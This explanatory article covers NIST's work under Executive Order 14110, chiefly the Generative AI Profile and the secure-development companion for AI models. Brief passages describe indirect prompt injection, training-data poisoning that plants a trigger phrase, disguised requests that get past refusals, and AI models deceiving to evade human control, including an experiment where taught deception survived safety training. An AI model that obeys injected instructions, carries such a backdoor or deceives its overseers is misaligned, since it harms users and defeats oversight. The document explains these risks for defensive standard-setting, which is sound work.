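# NIST's work on frontier AI under Executive Order 14110 and what became of it after the order was revoked

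## What the order asked of NIST in October 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave the US federal government instructions on the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). The order assigned much of its technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that publishes measurements, standards and guidance. NIST had roughly a year to produce guidance on testing powerful AI models, on the risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video), on secure software development and on several smaller subjects. When President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, some of the documents were final, some existed only as drafts and some had not appeared.

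An executive order binds federal agencies but does not by itself bind companies, and it cannot appropriate money. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, makes all the work subject to available appropriations and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

### How NIST's guidance comes to bind anyone

NIST describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. It cannot fine a company, license a product or order a model off the market. But some of its publications are mandatory for part of their audience.

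The strongest NIST documents are the Federal Information Processing Standards on computer security, which the Secretary of Commerce approves. In 2008 NIST described them as "compulsory and binding for federal agencies". Agency heads could once waive them, but a 2002 statute on federal information security superseded the law that allowed this, according to NIST's *FIPS General Information*. Each standard has an applicability section that determines whether agencies must use it. None of the documents NIST wrote under the 2023 order is one of these standards.

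NIST's computer-security guidelines, published as the Special Publication 800 series, are not binding on their own. According to NIST, statutes, regulations and White House budget office policies determine whether federal agencies must follow a given publication or are only encouraged to. Outside government, adoption is voluntary unless a contract requires it. For example, contractors must follow SP 800-171, on protecting sensitive but unclassified government information, when their contracts say so. The word "shall" in these publications marks what is needed to implement the document correctly, not whether the law requires anyone to implement it. Most of the AI documents belong to a separate "NIST AI" series, so NIST AI 800-1, a draft on the misuse of AI models, is not a Special Publication despite its number.

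State legislatures can also attach legal consequences to NIST's work. Texas, for instance, gives AI companies a defence against enforcement if they comply with a recognised risk-management framework such as NIST's. The framework remains voluntary, but a company that follows neither it nor another recognised framework cannot use this defence.

Courts can give guidance weight without any statute, although the evidence here is thinner. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains how. In a negligence case the claimant must show that the defendant fell short of a standard of care, and a South Carolina appeal court held in 2000 that industry standards are "often highly probative" of what that standard is. In 2012 a federal court in Florida called advisory guidelines admissible but not conclusive. Most states also allow evidence of industry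 standards when a court decides whether a product was defective. Compliance tends to help a company that faces punitive damages, but there are exceptions, such as a manufacturer that met the standards while resisting safer designs to save money. Fryc also writes that courts already use NIST's AI framework to define the standard of care. The two decisions cited for this are at least a decade older than the framework, so the claim is better read as a plausible prediction, by analogy, that courts will use it that way.

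### The AI Risk Management Framework and the statutes behind it

Several of the order's assignments build on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released on 26 January 2023, nine months before the order. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* says that NIST prepared it through a consensus process that included a request for information, several public drafts and multiple workshops, and that NIST intends it for voluntary use.

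NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* sorts the work of managing AI risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern applies to every stage of an organisation's risk management, while the other three can apply to a particular AI system at a particular point in its life. For example, a bank that wants a model to screen loan applications would decide under Govern who answers for the model and what level of risk the bank accepts. Under Map, it would set out where the model fits in the lending process, whom its errors could hurt and how. Under Measure, it would run tests, such as checking whether error rates differ between groups of applicants. Under Manage, it would use the results to decide whether to fix, restrict, monitor or drop the model. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories, and an accompanying playbook suggests actions for them.

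Federal agencies have no general duty to use the AI RMF either. Representative Ted Lieu's bill *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create one.

NIST wrote the framework because Congress told it to. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation, added a section on AI to NIST's governing statute. The section requires NIST to advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI, support a framework for reducing risk, and support standards for trustworthy systems and for detecting bias in training data and applications. It gave NIST two years to work on a "voluntary risk management framework", which NIST must update periodically. The framework must not require anyone to use specific information technology products, and it should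 align with international standards where appropriate.

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 added to these duties. It allows NIST to set up testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems under controlled conditions, including to find out when they fail or succumb to attack. A separate provision, in the U.S. Code's *National Institute of Standards and Technology for the Future* subchapter, directs NIST to "continue to support the development of artificial intelligence and data science" and to carry out the 2020 Act. The means include more scientific staff and research infrastructure, and guidelines that promote "safe and trustworthy" systems.

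No president can repeal these provisions by order. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, last updated in March 2026, marks the 2023 order as rescinded but still lists both acts as sources of the agency's AI work. The acts are broad and leave NIST's director a great deal of choice. The order added a list of particular products with deadlines, including red-teaming guidelines and a companion for generative AI, neither of which the acts require. The acts also do not guarantee money. The 2020 Act authorised $64 million for this work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, but an authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate funds, and this one names no amount for any later year.

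### The assignments

The order assigns most of the tasks to "the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the Director" of NIST, which in practice means NIST, and others to the Secretary alone. The calendar dates below are counted from 30 October 2023.

| Section | Task | Deadline | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Commerce, through NIST |
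| 4.1(a)(i)(B) | Companion to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, for generative AI and dual-use foundation models | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Commerce, through NIST |
| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | Launch of an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Commerce, through NIST |
| 4.1(a)(ii) | Guidelines for AI red-teaming, including guidelines on assessing and managing dual-use foundation models | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Commerce, through NIST |
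| 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | Testing environments such as testbeds, with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Commerce, through NIST |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | Start of work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | 180 days (27 April 2024) | Commerce, through NIST |
| 4.5(a) | Report on authenticating, labelling and detecting synthetic content | 240 days (26 June 2024) | Commerce |
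| 4.5(b) | Guidance on the same subjects | 180 days after the report | Commerce |
| 9(b) | Guidelines for evaluating differential-privacy guarantees | 365 days (29 October 2024) | Commerce, through NIST |
| 10.1(d)(i) | Guidelines, tools and practices to help agencies manage risks from their own AI | 90 days after the budget office's guidance | Commerce, through NIST |
| 11(b)(i) | Plan for global engagement on AI standards | 270 days (26 July 2024) | Commerce |
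| 11(b)(ii) | Report to the President on actions under the plan | 180 days after the plan | Commerce |

The order required NIST to complete the two companion documents and the red-teaming guidelines by their deadlines. For evaluation benchmarks, NIST had only to launch an initiative by the deadline, and for DNA screening it had only to "initiate an effort to engage" with industry.

Some deadlines also depended on when earlier tasks were finished. If Commerce had finished its plan for global standards on the last permitted day, the follow-up report to the President would have been due on 22 January 2025, two days after the order was revoked.

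Outside section 4.1, the order also gave NIST work under section 4.4 on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Companies make these to order for laboratories, and the fear was that AI could help someone design a dangerous sequence and then buy it. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening the orders and the customers who place them. NIST had to supply the technical detail: specifications for screening, good practice for managing and securing databases of worrying sequences, implementation guides, and ways to check that a provider conforms.

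Section 4.5 concerns synthetic content, which the order defines as information that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly modified. It required Commerce to report on existing and possible methods for tracing where content came from, labelling it (for instance by watermarking, which embeds a hard-to-remove signal in the output) and detecting it. The report also had to cover ways to prevent generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Commerce had to send it to the budget office and the national security adviser, but the clause did not require Commerce to publish it.

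Section 9(b) required NIST to write guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical way to release information about a group while provably limiting what anyone can learn about a single member. It usually works by adding calibrated random noise. Agencies and vendors can claim this guarantee but implement it badly. The guidelines had to describe the factors that affect whether such a safeguard works and the common ways it fails in practice.

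NIST was not entirely consistent about which tasks were its own. In its December 2023 request for public comment, NIST (2023) described the synthetic content report and the standards plan as the Secretary's deliverables, to which it was contributing. NIST's list of its responsibilities under the order includes both without that qualification and leaves out the support for other agencies under section 10.1.

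### Dual-use foundation models and red-teaming

Two definitions in section 3 of the order set the scope of the most consequential assignments. The first defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that meets five conditions.

Under the order, a dual-use foundation model is an AI model that meets five conditions. It is trained on broad data rather than data collected for one narrow job. It "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns by predicting missing pieces of raw text or images, without examples labeled by people; the word "generally" allows for models that learn in other ways. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. It is applicable across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public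 health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. The first is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is enabling powerful offensive hacking by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The third is evading human control through deception or obfuscation, a risk that comes from the model's own behaviour and does not require a malicious user. The order introduces these examples with "such as", so other serious risks could count too.

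Under the definition's closing sentence, technical safeguards do not exempt a model. A developer could not avoid the label by training its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, because the definition depends on what the underlying model can do. This rule and the wording on easy modification matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can often remove the safeguards from those models.

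Anyone can check a model's size and the breadth of its data from its technical records, but dangerous capability is much harder to establish because it requires tests, and in October 2023 NIST had yet to write guidance on those tests. The definition therefore depended on a science of evaluation that barely existed. Section 4.2 of the order avoided this problem by setting a provisional threshold of training computation for developers' reporting duty.

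The order defines "AI red-teaming" as organised testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. The testing is "often" done in a controlled environment and with the developer, but neither is required, so an outside group that tests a public product without permission could still be red-teaming. The testers most often use adversarial methods. In ordinary computer security, a red team plays the attacker and tries to break in. The order's definition is broader and covers discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and limitations, as well as the potential for misuse. It would include testing whether a loan model treats two groups of applicants unequally, even though that flaw involves no attacker.

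The order called for guidelines to help developers, "especially of dual-use foundation models", conduct red-teaming, but it did not settle whether they should test the model itself or a particular system that uses it. The order treats a model as one component of an information system, but describes red-teaming as testing an AI system, meaning any software, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI. The same model can behave quite differently inside a chatbot with filters and inside a program that can run code.

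### What other agencies had to do

NIST's assignments sat among tasks for other offices, and several of those offices belong to the same department.

- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control agency, took on the reporting duty for developers of powerful models. Section 4.2 names only the Secretary of Commerce.
- The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), also part of Commerce, had 270 days under section 4.6 to consult the public and report to the President on dual-use foundation models with widely available weights.
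- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had 150 days under section 10.1(b) to issue guidance on how federal agencies should use AI. NIST's supporting work for agencies was to follow it.
- The Energy Department had 270 days under section 4.1(b) to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds, with at least the ability to assess nuclear, biological, chemical and infrastructure threats.

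NIST's role was advisory, but some of these related tasks, which fell to other agencies, would have given force to its documents. Companies that reported under section 4.2 had to include the results of red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". OMB was to set minimum practices, drawn partly from the AI RMF, for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security had to work the AI RMF into safety guidelines for the operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. Within 240 days of those guidelines being completed, White House officials were to coordinate steps towards making all or suitable parts of them mandatory.

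### The AI Safety Institute and the first request for comment

The order does not mention the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), which later took over the most prominent part of NIST's work on advanced models. Commerce announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the signing, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was attending the AI Safety Summit in Britain. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed it inside NIST and assigned it to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute would support the department's duties under the order by developing standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and would provide test environments for researchers. Neither the order nor the 2020 Act had created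 the institute, so a later Commerce secretary was able to rename and redirect it in June 2025 without a vote in Congress.

NIST (2023) invited outside organisations with relevant expertise, data, models or facilities to join the institute's consortium. They had to send a letter of interest by 2 December 2023 and then sign a cooperative research agreement. A year after the order, the U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 280 members. In early 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi, previously NIST's federal AI standards coordinator, as its chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

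AISI handled only some of the assignments. According to NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024), a separate unit, the NIST AI Innovation Lab, coordinated most of the documents, including the two companions. AISI produced the draft on misuse of dual-use foundation models, and NIST's Material Measurement Laboratory handled nucleic acid screening.

NIST first put formal questions to the public on 21 December 2023 and accepted answers until 2 February 2024, 175 days before the main deadline. The request covered generative AI risk, evaluation, red-teaming, synthetic content and global standards; NIST handled cybersecurity, privacy, DNA screening and support for agencies separately. Many of the questions show how much was unsettled. On red-teaming, NIST asked where the method is most useful, what it misses, in what order a team should proceed, who should be on the team and whether small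 organisations can afford it. It also asked whether "the appropriate unit of analysis" was models, systems or deployments, which the order's definitions had left open.

In its request, NIST asked how to evaluate whether a model adds to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks or helps hackers, and what goes wrong when one developer refines another's model. It also asked how well labels on synthetic content survive editing and how easily a malicious actor could get round them. NIST refused confidential submissions and made all comments part of the public record. This kept the process open, but a company with unpublished test results had to disclose them to everyone or leave them out.

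In *Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks*, an early plan for the testing assignments, NIST committed to combining the answers with the work of its public working group on generative AI and publishing the result as a draft for another round of comment.

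## The generative AI risk profile, April to July 2024

NIST published that draft on 29 April 2024 and the final version on 26 July 2024, the order's deadline. The final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests 212 actions for managing them.

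A profile applies the AI RMF to one setting, application or technology. The framework lists outcomes for any organisation that uses AI. Under Govern 1.1, for example, an organisation should understand, manage and document the legal requirements that apply to its AI. For that outcome, the Generative AI Profile suggests aligning the development and use of generative AI with the law on data privacy, copyright and intellectual property. NIST calls the profile "cross-sectoral" because it covers activities that many industries share, such as using large language models or buying cloud services. The profile supplements the framework, so a bank that runs a customer-service chatbot would still use the AI RMF and its playbook, and add the profile's suggestions where they fit.

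### From working group to final text

The public working group, which NIST ran through an online workspace, supplied the document's main themes. The group had more than 2,500 members, according to *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*. It covered only four subjects: governance, testing before deployment, content provenance (records of where content came from and how it has changed) and the disclosure of incidents. The suggested actions mostly address these four. NIST left out the parts of the AI RMF that the group had not covered and wrote that it might add them later.

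The public had until 2 June 2024 to comment on the April draft of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). NIST asked in the draft whether it should group the risks and whether it could combine or condense some of the actions. Commenters included Amazon, the American Bankers Association, the AI evaluation group Apollo Research and three music-industry associations.

The final profile has about half as many actions as the draft. In April, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced "more than 400" actions and 13 risks, although the draft lists 12 risks. In July, the department's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* put the total number of actions at "just over 200". The final tables contain 58 actions under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage.

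NIST also dropped the draft's only way of setting priorities, and the final version has no minimum set of actions. The April draft had marked some of the framework's subcategories with a star as "foundational", meaning that their actions were the minimum an organisation should take. The star was not very selective, since 11 of 14 subcategories in the Govern function had one.

Some changes strengthened the text on advanced models. Under Govern 1.3, where an organisation decides how much risk management it needs, the final version adds testing for weapons capability and stopping a project. Under Govern 2.1, it adds an action on bringing in national security professionals when a system may raise security risks. NIST also widened the scope. The draft used "generative AI" to mean mainly dual-use foundation models, while the final version covers generative foundation models in general, including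 those too weak to meet the order's definition of dual-use.

The final text, however, was weaker on loss of control. The draft's entry on human-AI configuration, the risk that covers how people and AI systems interact, included wrongly specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. NIST cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to deceive and standard safety techniques then failed to correct it. The final entry contains none of this. NIST instead states a general rule that the profile covers risks with existing empirical evidence and leaves out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That rule does not fully explain the deletion, because the experiment was evidence that deception can survive safety training once someone has put it there, though not that models develop it unprompted. The profile therefore leaves out loss of control, one of the three dangers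 that the 2023 order had given as examples.

### The twelve risks

The final list runs in roughly alphabetical order, not in order of severity:

- **CBRN information or capabilities:** easier access to knowledge or design help for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
- **Confabulation:** confident but false output, which many people call hallucination.
- **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** threats, incitement, hate speech, and encouragement of self-harm or crime.
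- **Data privacy:** leaks of personal data, and inferences about a person from scattered information.
- **Environmental impacts:** the resources that training and running models consume, and the resulting damage to ecosystems.
- **Harmful bias or homogenisation:** worse results for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike.
- **Human-AI configuration:** people trusting a system too much or too little, treating it as human, or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
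- **Information integrity:** easy production of misleading content, including large disinformation campaigns.
- **Information security:** help for hackers, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves.
- **Intellectual property:** unauthorised copying of protected works, and exposure of trade secrets.
- **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** synthetic child sexual abuse material, and intimate images of adults without their consent.
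- **Value chain and component integration:** data, models or software from suppliers that an organisation has not vetted or cannot trace.

NIST was cautious in its claims about chemical and biological weapons. It cited research, including a RAND study, which found that language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offers. Producing and using a chemical or biological agent also takes expertise, materials and infrastructure. How much AI adds to the danger therefore depends on what is stopping an attacker. A chatbot might help an attacker who struggles to find and understand published information, but its written answers may help much less if the attacker lacks laboratory skill. NIST discussed specialised biological and chemical design tools separately because they might help someone design new harmful agents. The finding of minimal help applies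 to the models that researchers had tested by mid-2024 and doesn't show how much help the far more capable models of 2026 could give.

The information security entry combines two problems. Models can help attackers find software flaws and write code to exploit them, and attackers can also target the models themselves. In a direct prompt injection, an attacker enters an instruction to make the system misbehave. In an indirect one, the attacker plants the instruction in material the system is likely to retrieve, such as a web page, without needing direct access to the system. According to NIST, security researchers had already shown that indirect injection could steal proprietary data and run malicious code on a remote machine. Attackers can also poison training data to change how a model behaves. Because the profile puts both problems under one label, a reader cannot tell from the label alone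 whether an action concerns the danger to other people, as tests of a model's hacking ability do, or the security of the developer's own system, as access controls do.

Language models confabulate because they predict the next word or word fragment from patterns in their training data, which often produces true statements but does not guarantee them. NIST called confabulation "not an inherent flaw" of language models in the draft, but a natural result of their design in the final version. The false output can include invented citations or plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, which make people more likely to trust it. NIST gives the example of a false summary of patient records that leads a doctor to make the wrong diagnosis. In images, audio and video, however, invention may be what the user wants.

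The value chain entry covers the components that a developer or customer gets from someone else, such as datasets, ready-trained models and software libraries. NIST gives three reasons why these are a bigger problem in generative AI than in ordinary software. The training data may be too large for people to check. Foundation models are hard to train, so many products reuse the same few. And companies may build generative AI into a wide range of other devices and services. A fault in one widely used model can therefore spread to many products, and a company at the end of the chain may struggle to find out which component caused it. Tests can also be faulty, because some common benchmark datasets contain wrongly labelled answers.

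### How the profile links actions to risks

Each action has a code that ties it to the AI RMF. In MS-2.6-006, "MS" stands for Measure, "2.6" is the framework's subcategory on regular safety evaluation, and "006" marks the sixth suggested action under it. The other prefixes are GV for Govern, MP for Map and MG for Manage. The action is to verify that a system properly handles queries that could lead to malicious or illegal use, including cyber-attacks and the creation of weapons. Next to the action, NIST names the risks it addresses, in this case CBRN and information security. Below each table, NIST lists the roles that may be involved, such as domain experts or the staff who monitor a system in operation.

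A company can therefore start from a subcategory and find its actions, or start from a risk and collect every action with that tag. Searching by tag can miss relevant actions, however. MP-2.3-003, on fact-checking a system's output, is tagged for information integrity but not for confabulation. The codes also changed after NIST's April draft, so a checklist based on that draft will point to the wrong entries. For example, the draft's MS-2.6-010 is now MS-2.6-006.

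Thirty-one actions have the CBRN tag. A developer planning a large general-purpose chatbot could use them to manage the risk that it will help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

Under Govern, GV-1.3-003 suggests that developers establish a test plan and a response policy before building a model, so that they periodically evaluate it for CBRN and hacking risks. GV-1.3-002 suggests minimum thresholds as part of the decision whether to deploy, and GV-1.3-007 suggests a plan to halt development or deployment if the system poses "unacceptable negative risk". GV-2.1-004 suggests involving national security professionals.

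Under Map, the developer would identify foreseeable illegal uses that exceed its risk tolerance (MP-1.1-004). It would also set policies for collecting and keeping training data that account for "inappropriate CBRN information" (MP-4.1-005). For a chatbot, this might mean deciding how to treat scientific papers that describe dangerous methods.

Under Measure, the developer would check whether the training data contains such information (MS-2.6-002). It would then test whether the chatbot properly handles requests for help with weapons (MS-2.6-006) and regularly look for ways around its safeguards (MS-2.6-007). The second test can find failures that the first misses, since a chatbot may refuse a plain request but comply when a user disguises it.

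Under the Manage function, the developer would take reasonable measures to review the training data for weapons information and remove it where appropriate (MG-3.1-004). After release, it would monitor the system for CBRN risks and check that the monitoring works (MG-4.1-002). If monitoring revealed a serious problem, the developer could use the plan it made under GV-1.3-007.

These steps give the developer a reasonable sequence of work, but none of the 31 actions specifies how much help to an attacker is too much. Two developers could therefore follow every step, get the same test results and reach opposite decisions about release.

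### Testing, provenance and incidents

An appendix covers the working group's four subjects in more detail. NIST wrote that current methods of testing before deployment may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to real use. Passing a professional licensing exam, for instance, does not establish that a model can do the job reliably, because the exam is meant for people. Attempts to break a model's safeguards may turn up failures without measuring reliability systematically. Small changes in a prompt can change a benchmark result, and real users work in far more varied situations than a test dataset contains.

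NIST's partial remedy is "structured public feedback", which includes focus groups, surveys, field tests and red-teaming. Field tests simulate the conditions in which people will use a system, and with large groups of users they can help estimate how likely a harm is. For red-teaming, NIST describes four kinds of team:

- ordinary users, who can be more effective in large groups;
- specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity;
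- a mixture of the two, in which experts might check or modify prompts that the public has written;
- people working with a generative AI system, which can cost less than people alone.

The quality of red-teaming results depends on the team's background and expertise, and organisations should analyse the findings further before acting on them. MS-1.3-003 adds that people who helped develop a model should not red-team it. The profile does not specify how many testers to use, how long they should work or what result counts as a failure. A 2024 red-teaming event tested the profile in practice.

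Organisations can track provenance by attaching metadata to content, embedding watermarks or computing digital fingerprints that identify a file. The choices involve trade-offs, such as between a watermark's durability and the computing it needs. Under MS-2.7-005, an organisation would measure how often its methods wrongly flag authentic content and how often they miss synthetic content. NIST also suggests studying how people respond to the labels, since a technically reliable label has little value if readers misunderstand it.

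NIST wrote that there were no formal channels for reporting and documenting harm from AI. Several public databases existed, but their operators decided case by case what to record. Some based that decision on the amount of media coverage, so serious incidents that attracted no press could go unrecorded. GV-4.3-002 suggests minimum contents for a report, including the system, the date, a description, the impact and the people affected. GV-2.1-001 mentions public databases as a way to inform others, and MG-4.3-003 covers cases where existing law already requires a report, such as breaches of health data or crashes of autonomous vehicles. Outside those cases, a company can keep thorough internal records without publishing them.

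### No priorities and no thresholds

The removal of the starred minimum left organisations with a long list of actions and little help in choosing from it. A small company that could carry out only twenty would have to work out for itself which matter most. The profile gives an action on measuring energy use the same standing as one on testing for weapons assistance. The number of actions for each risk does not indicate its importance either. More than 70 actions have the information integrity tag, compared with 31 for CBRN and 4 for environmental impacts. Much of the difference comes from the working group's interest in content provenance, which appears in dozens of actions.

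The lack of thresholds is more serious for frontier models. NIST suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and halt a system whose risk is unacceptable, but it gives no threshold and no test for "unacceptable". It comes closest when it mentions imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring and possible large-scale risks. An outside reviewer could check whether a developer had a plan, but could not use the profile to judge whether the plan was strict enough.

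The list also mixes very different kinds of problems. Confabulation is a technical fault, weapons assistance depends on a malicious user, and much environmental damage builds up across a whole industry. NIST had raised the question of how to sort the risks, but it offered only an optional scheme in a footnote, which grouped them into technical faults, human misuse and effects on society. Data privacy appears in all three groups, which suggests that the risks would have been hard to divide cleanly.

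NIST had reasons for this flexibility besides the framework being voluntary. The profile's readers range from developers of large models to companies that buy a chatbot, and an action that suits one may be irrelevant to another. NIST also pointed to the "generally immature state of the science" of measuring AI and its safety. If researchers cannot yet measure a risk reliably, a numerical limit might give false confidence.

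These reasons are convincing for a risk such as confabulation, where the acceptable error rate depends on whether the system writes fiction or summarises medical records. They are weaker for weapons, because the people who would suffer from a developer's mistake have no say in how much risk the developer accepts. Voluntary guidance can also recommend limits, or at least a minimum, without forcing anyone to adopt them, as NIST's own draft had done with its starred subcategories.

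### The current edition

As of December 2026, NIST appears not to have revised, replaced or withdrawn the profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*). After an update on 8 April 2026, the agency's publication page still offered the July 2024 edition, with no notice of withdrawal. The April 2024 draft, by contrast, opens with a warning that the final version superseded it. The page's summary still describes the profile as a product of President Biden's order.

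NIST has not published the revisions to the profile that it foresaw in 2024, which would cover more risks and more of the framework's subcategories. Because every action code in the profile refers to AI RMF 1.0, the 2025 instruction to revise that framework could eventually force NIST to renumber or rewrite the profile. Until then, anyone who relies on the profile, including companies that invoke the Texas statute that names it, is using a description of generative AI from mid-2024.

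## Secure development practices for AI models, July 2024

On 26 July 2024, the day it released the final Generative AI Profile, NIST also published SP 800-218A, the second companion that the order had required. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is narrower than the Generative AI Profile and covers cybersecurity during the development of AI models. Its main concerns are theft, tampering and poisoned training data. It does not cover what a malicious customer might do with a model.

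NIST gathered suggestions at a workshop in January 2024. Booth and colleagues then published a draft for comment on the same timetable as the Generative AI Profile. One of the six authors worked at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect federal networks, and another worked at a private security firm.

### The base framework

The profile extends the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which NIST publishes as SP 800-218. Version 1.1 dates from February 2022. Few standard descriptions of how to build software cover security in detail, so NIST collected established practices that a company can add to whatever process it already uses. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF* sorts them into four groups:

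- **Prepare the Organization (PO):** get people, processes and tools ready, for example by training developers and separating the computers they use for building and testing.
- **Protect the Software (PS):** keep every component safe from tampering and unauthorised access.
- **Produce Well-Secured Software (PW):** design, write and test the software so that releases have as few vulnerabilities as possible.
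- **Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV):** find the flaws that remain after release, fix them and prevent similar ones.

Each group contains practices, and each practice contains tasks. PW.4.4, for instance, is a task under the fourth practice in the PW group. The tasks describe results, and the company chooses the tools.

SP 800-218A is a "community profile", NIST's term for a version of the framework adapted to one use. Readers need both documents because the profile does not repeat the base framework's examples.

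### New and changed tasks

The profile lists 48 tasks. NIST took 39 from version 1.1 without changes, modified three and wrote six new ones.

| Task | Status | What the developer does | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO.1.3 | Modified | Tell suppliers of commercial components what security they must provide | Medium |
| PO.5.3 | New | Continuously monitor development environments for suspicious activity | High |
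| PS.1.2 | New | Protect training, testing, fine-tuning and alignment data from unauthorised access and changes | High |
| PS.1.3 | New | Protect model weights and configuration parameters in the same way | High |
| PS.3.2 | Modified | Record, protect and share the origin of every component in a release | Medium |
| PW.2.1 | Modified | Review the design with both an independent person and automated tools | High |
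| PW.3.1 | New | Analyse data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before use | High |
| PW.3.2 | New | Track where data came from, and document which data have no known origin | Medium |
| PW.3.3 | New | Include adversarial samples in training and testing data | Medium |

Most of the new tasks concern data and weights, because a model's behaviour depends on them as well as on its code. NIST also widened two existing practices. PS.1 now covers data as well as code, and PO.5 now covers securing the systems that train models.

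NIST usually adds advice specific to AI even where a task is unchanged, though ten tasks have no additions. Each addition is a recommendation (R), a consideration (C) or a note (N), so PS.1.1.R4 is the fourth recommendation under PS.1.1.

Unlike the Generative AI Profile, this profile ranks its tasks, giving 21 high priority, 22 medium and five low. The ranking shows a company with little money where NIST would begin, but it is only a starting point, and NIST expects organisations to adapt or omit items according to risk and cost.

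### Checking the training data

Poisoned training data could, for example, teach a model to approve any request that contains a certain phrase. Under PW.3.1, the developer first verifies the data's integrity and, when possible, their origin. It then chooses suitable ways to analyze and clean the data, such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and considers adding human review.

Developers commonly have some data of unknown origin. In PW.3.2, NIST accepts that they cannot always verify where data came from, but recommends that they record what is unknown. In PW.3.3, it recommends including adversarial samples in the data, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, so that the model can learn to resist them. NIST also recommends that developers test these samples and control their use.

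Under PS.1.2, the developer should restrict access to the stored data, monitor them continuously for changes and consider keeping a secure copy. The copied data may help to explain a fault that appears later, according to a note under RV.3.1.

These tasks catch different attacks. A developer can detect tampering with stored data by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. But if an attacker poisoned a web page before the developer collected it, the hash will still match. Only the analysis under PW.3.1 could reveal the poisoning, and NIST does not specify how many poisoned examples an adequate method should find.

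### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. The profile therefore puts weights under PS.1.1, the existing task on storing code, under which each person or program should have only the access its work requires. Recommendation PS.1.1.R4 permits only indirect access to weights, which could mean that staff can query a model but cannot open or copy the file. NIST also asks developers to consider preventing all human access.

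Under PS.1.3, developers should also keep weights apart from training data and monitor them continuously. They should add measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and computers with no network connection. Under PO.5.3, monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold.

NIST does not specify which attackers these defences should stop. A small company that fears a careless employee and a leading laboratory that fears a foreign intelligence service could both follow PS.1.3 and end up with very different levels of protection. The misuse-risk draft, covered in the next section, also includes advice on weight theft.

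The advice fits closed models best. For weights that anyone can download, PS.1.3 recommends checking integrity but not monitoring secrecy. PS.1.1.R4 has no such exception, so a developer that releases its weights would have to disregard that recommendation.

### Model producers, system producers and buyers

Booth and colleagues wrote for three types of organisation: those that produce models, those that build software on those models, and those that acquire the resulting systems. Their table does not assign tasks to each type, but readers can infer much of who does what from what each one controls.

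A model producer controls the training data and the weights, so it is mainly responsible for PW.3 and PS.1.3. It can also publish hashes or digital signatures under PS.2.1 so that others can check their copies. A system producer that uses someone else's model would check that model under PW.4.4. The system producer would also follow PW.5.1 by logging and validating the model's inputs and outputs, encoding them so that they cannot run unauthorised code, and cleaning or dropping bad ones.

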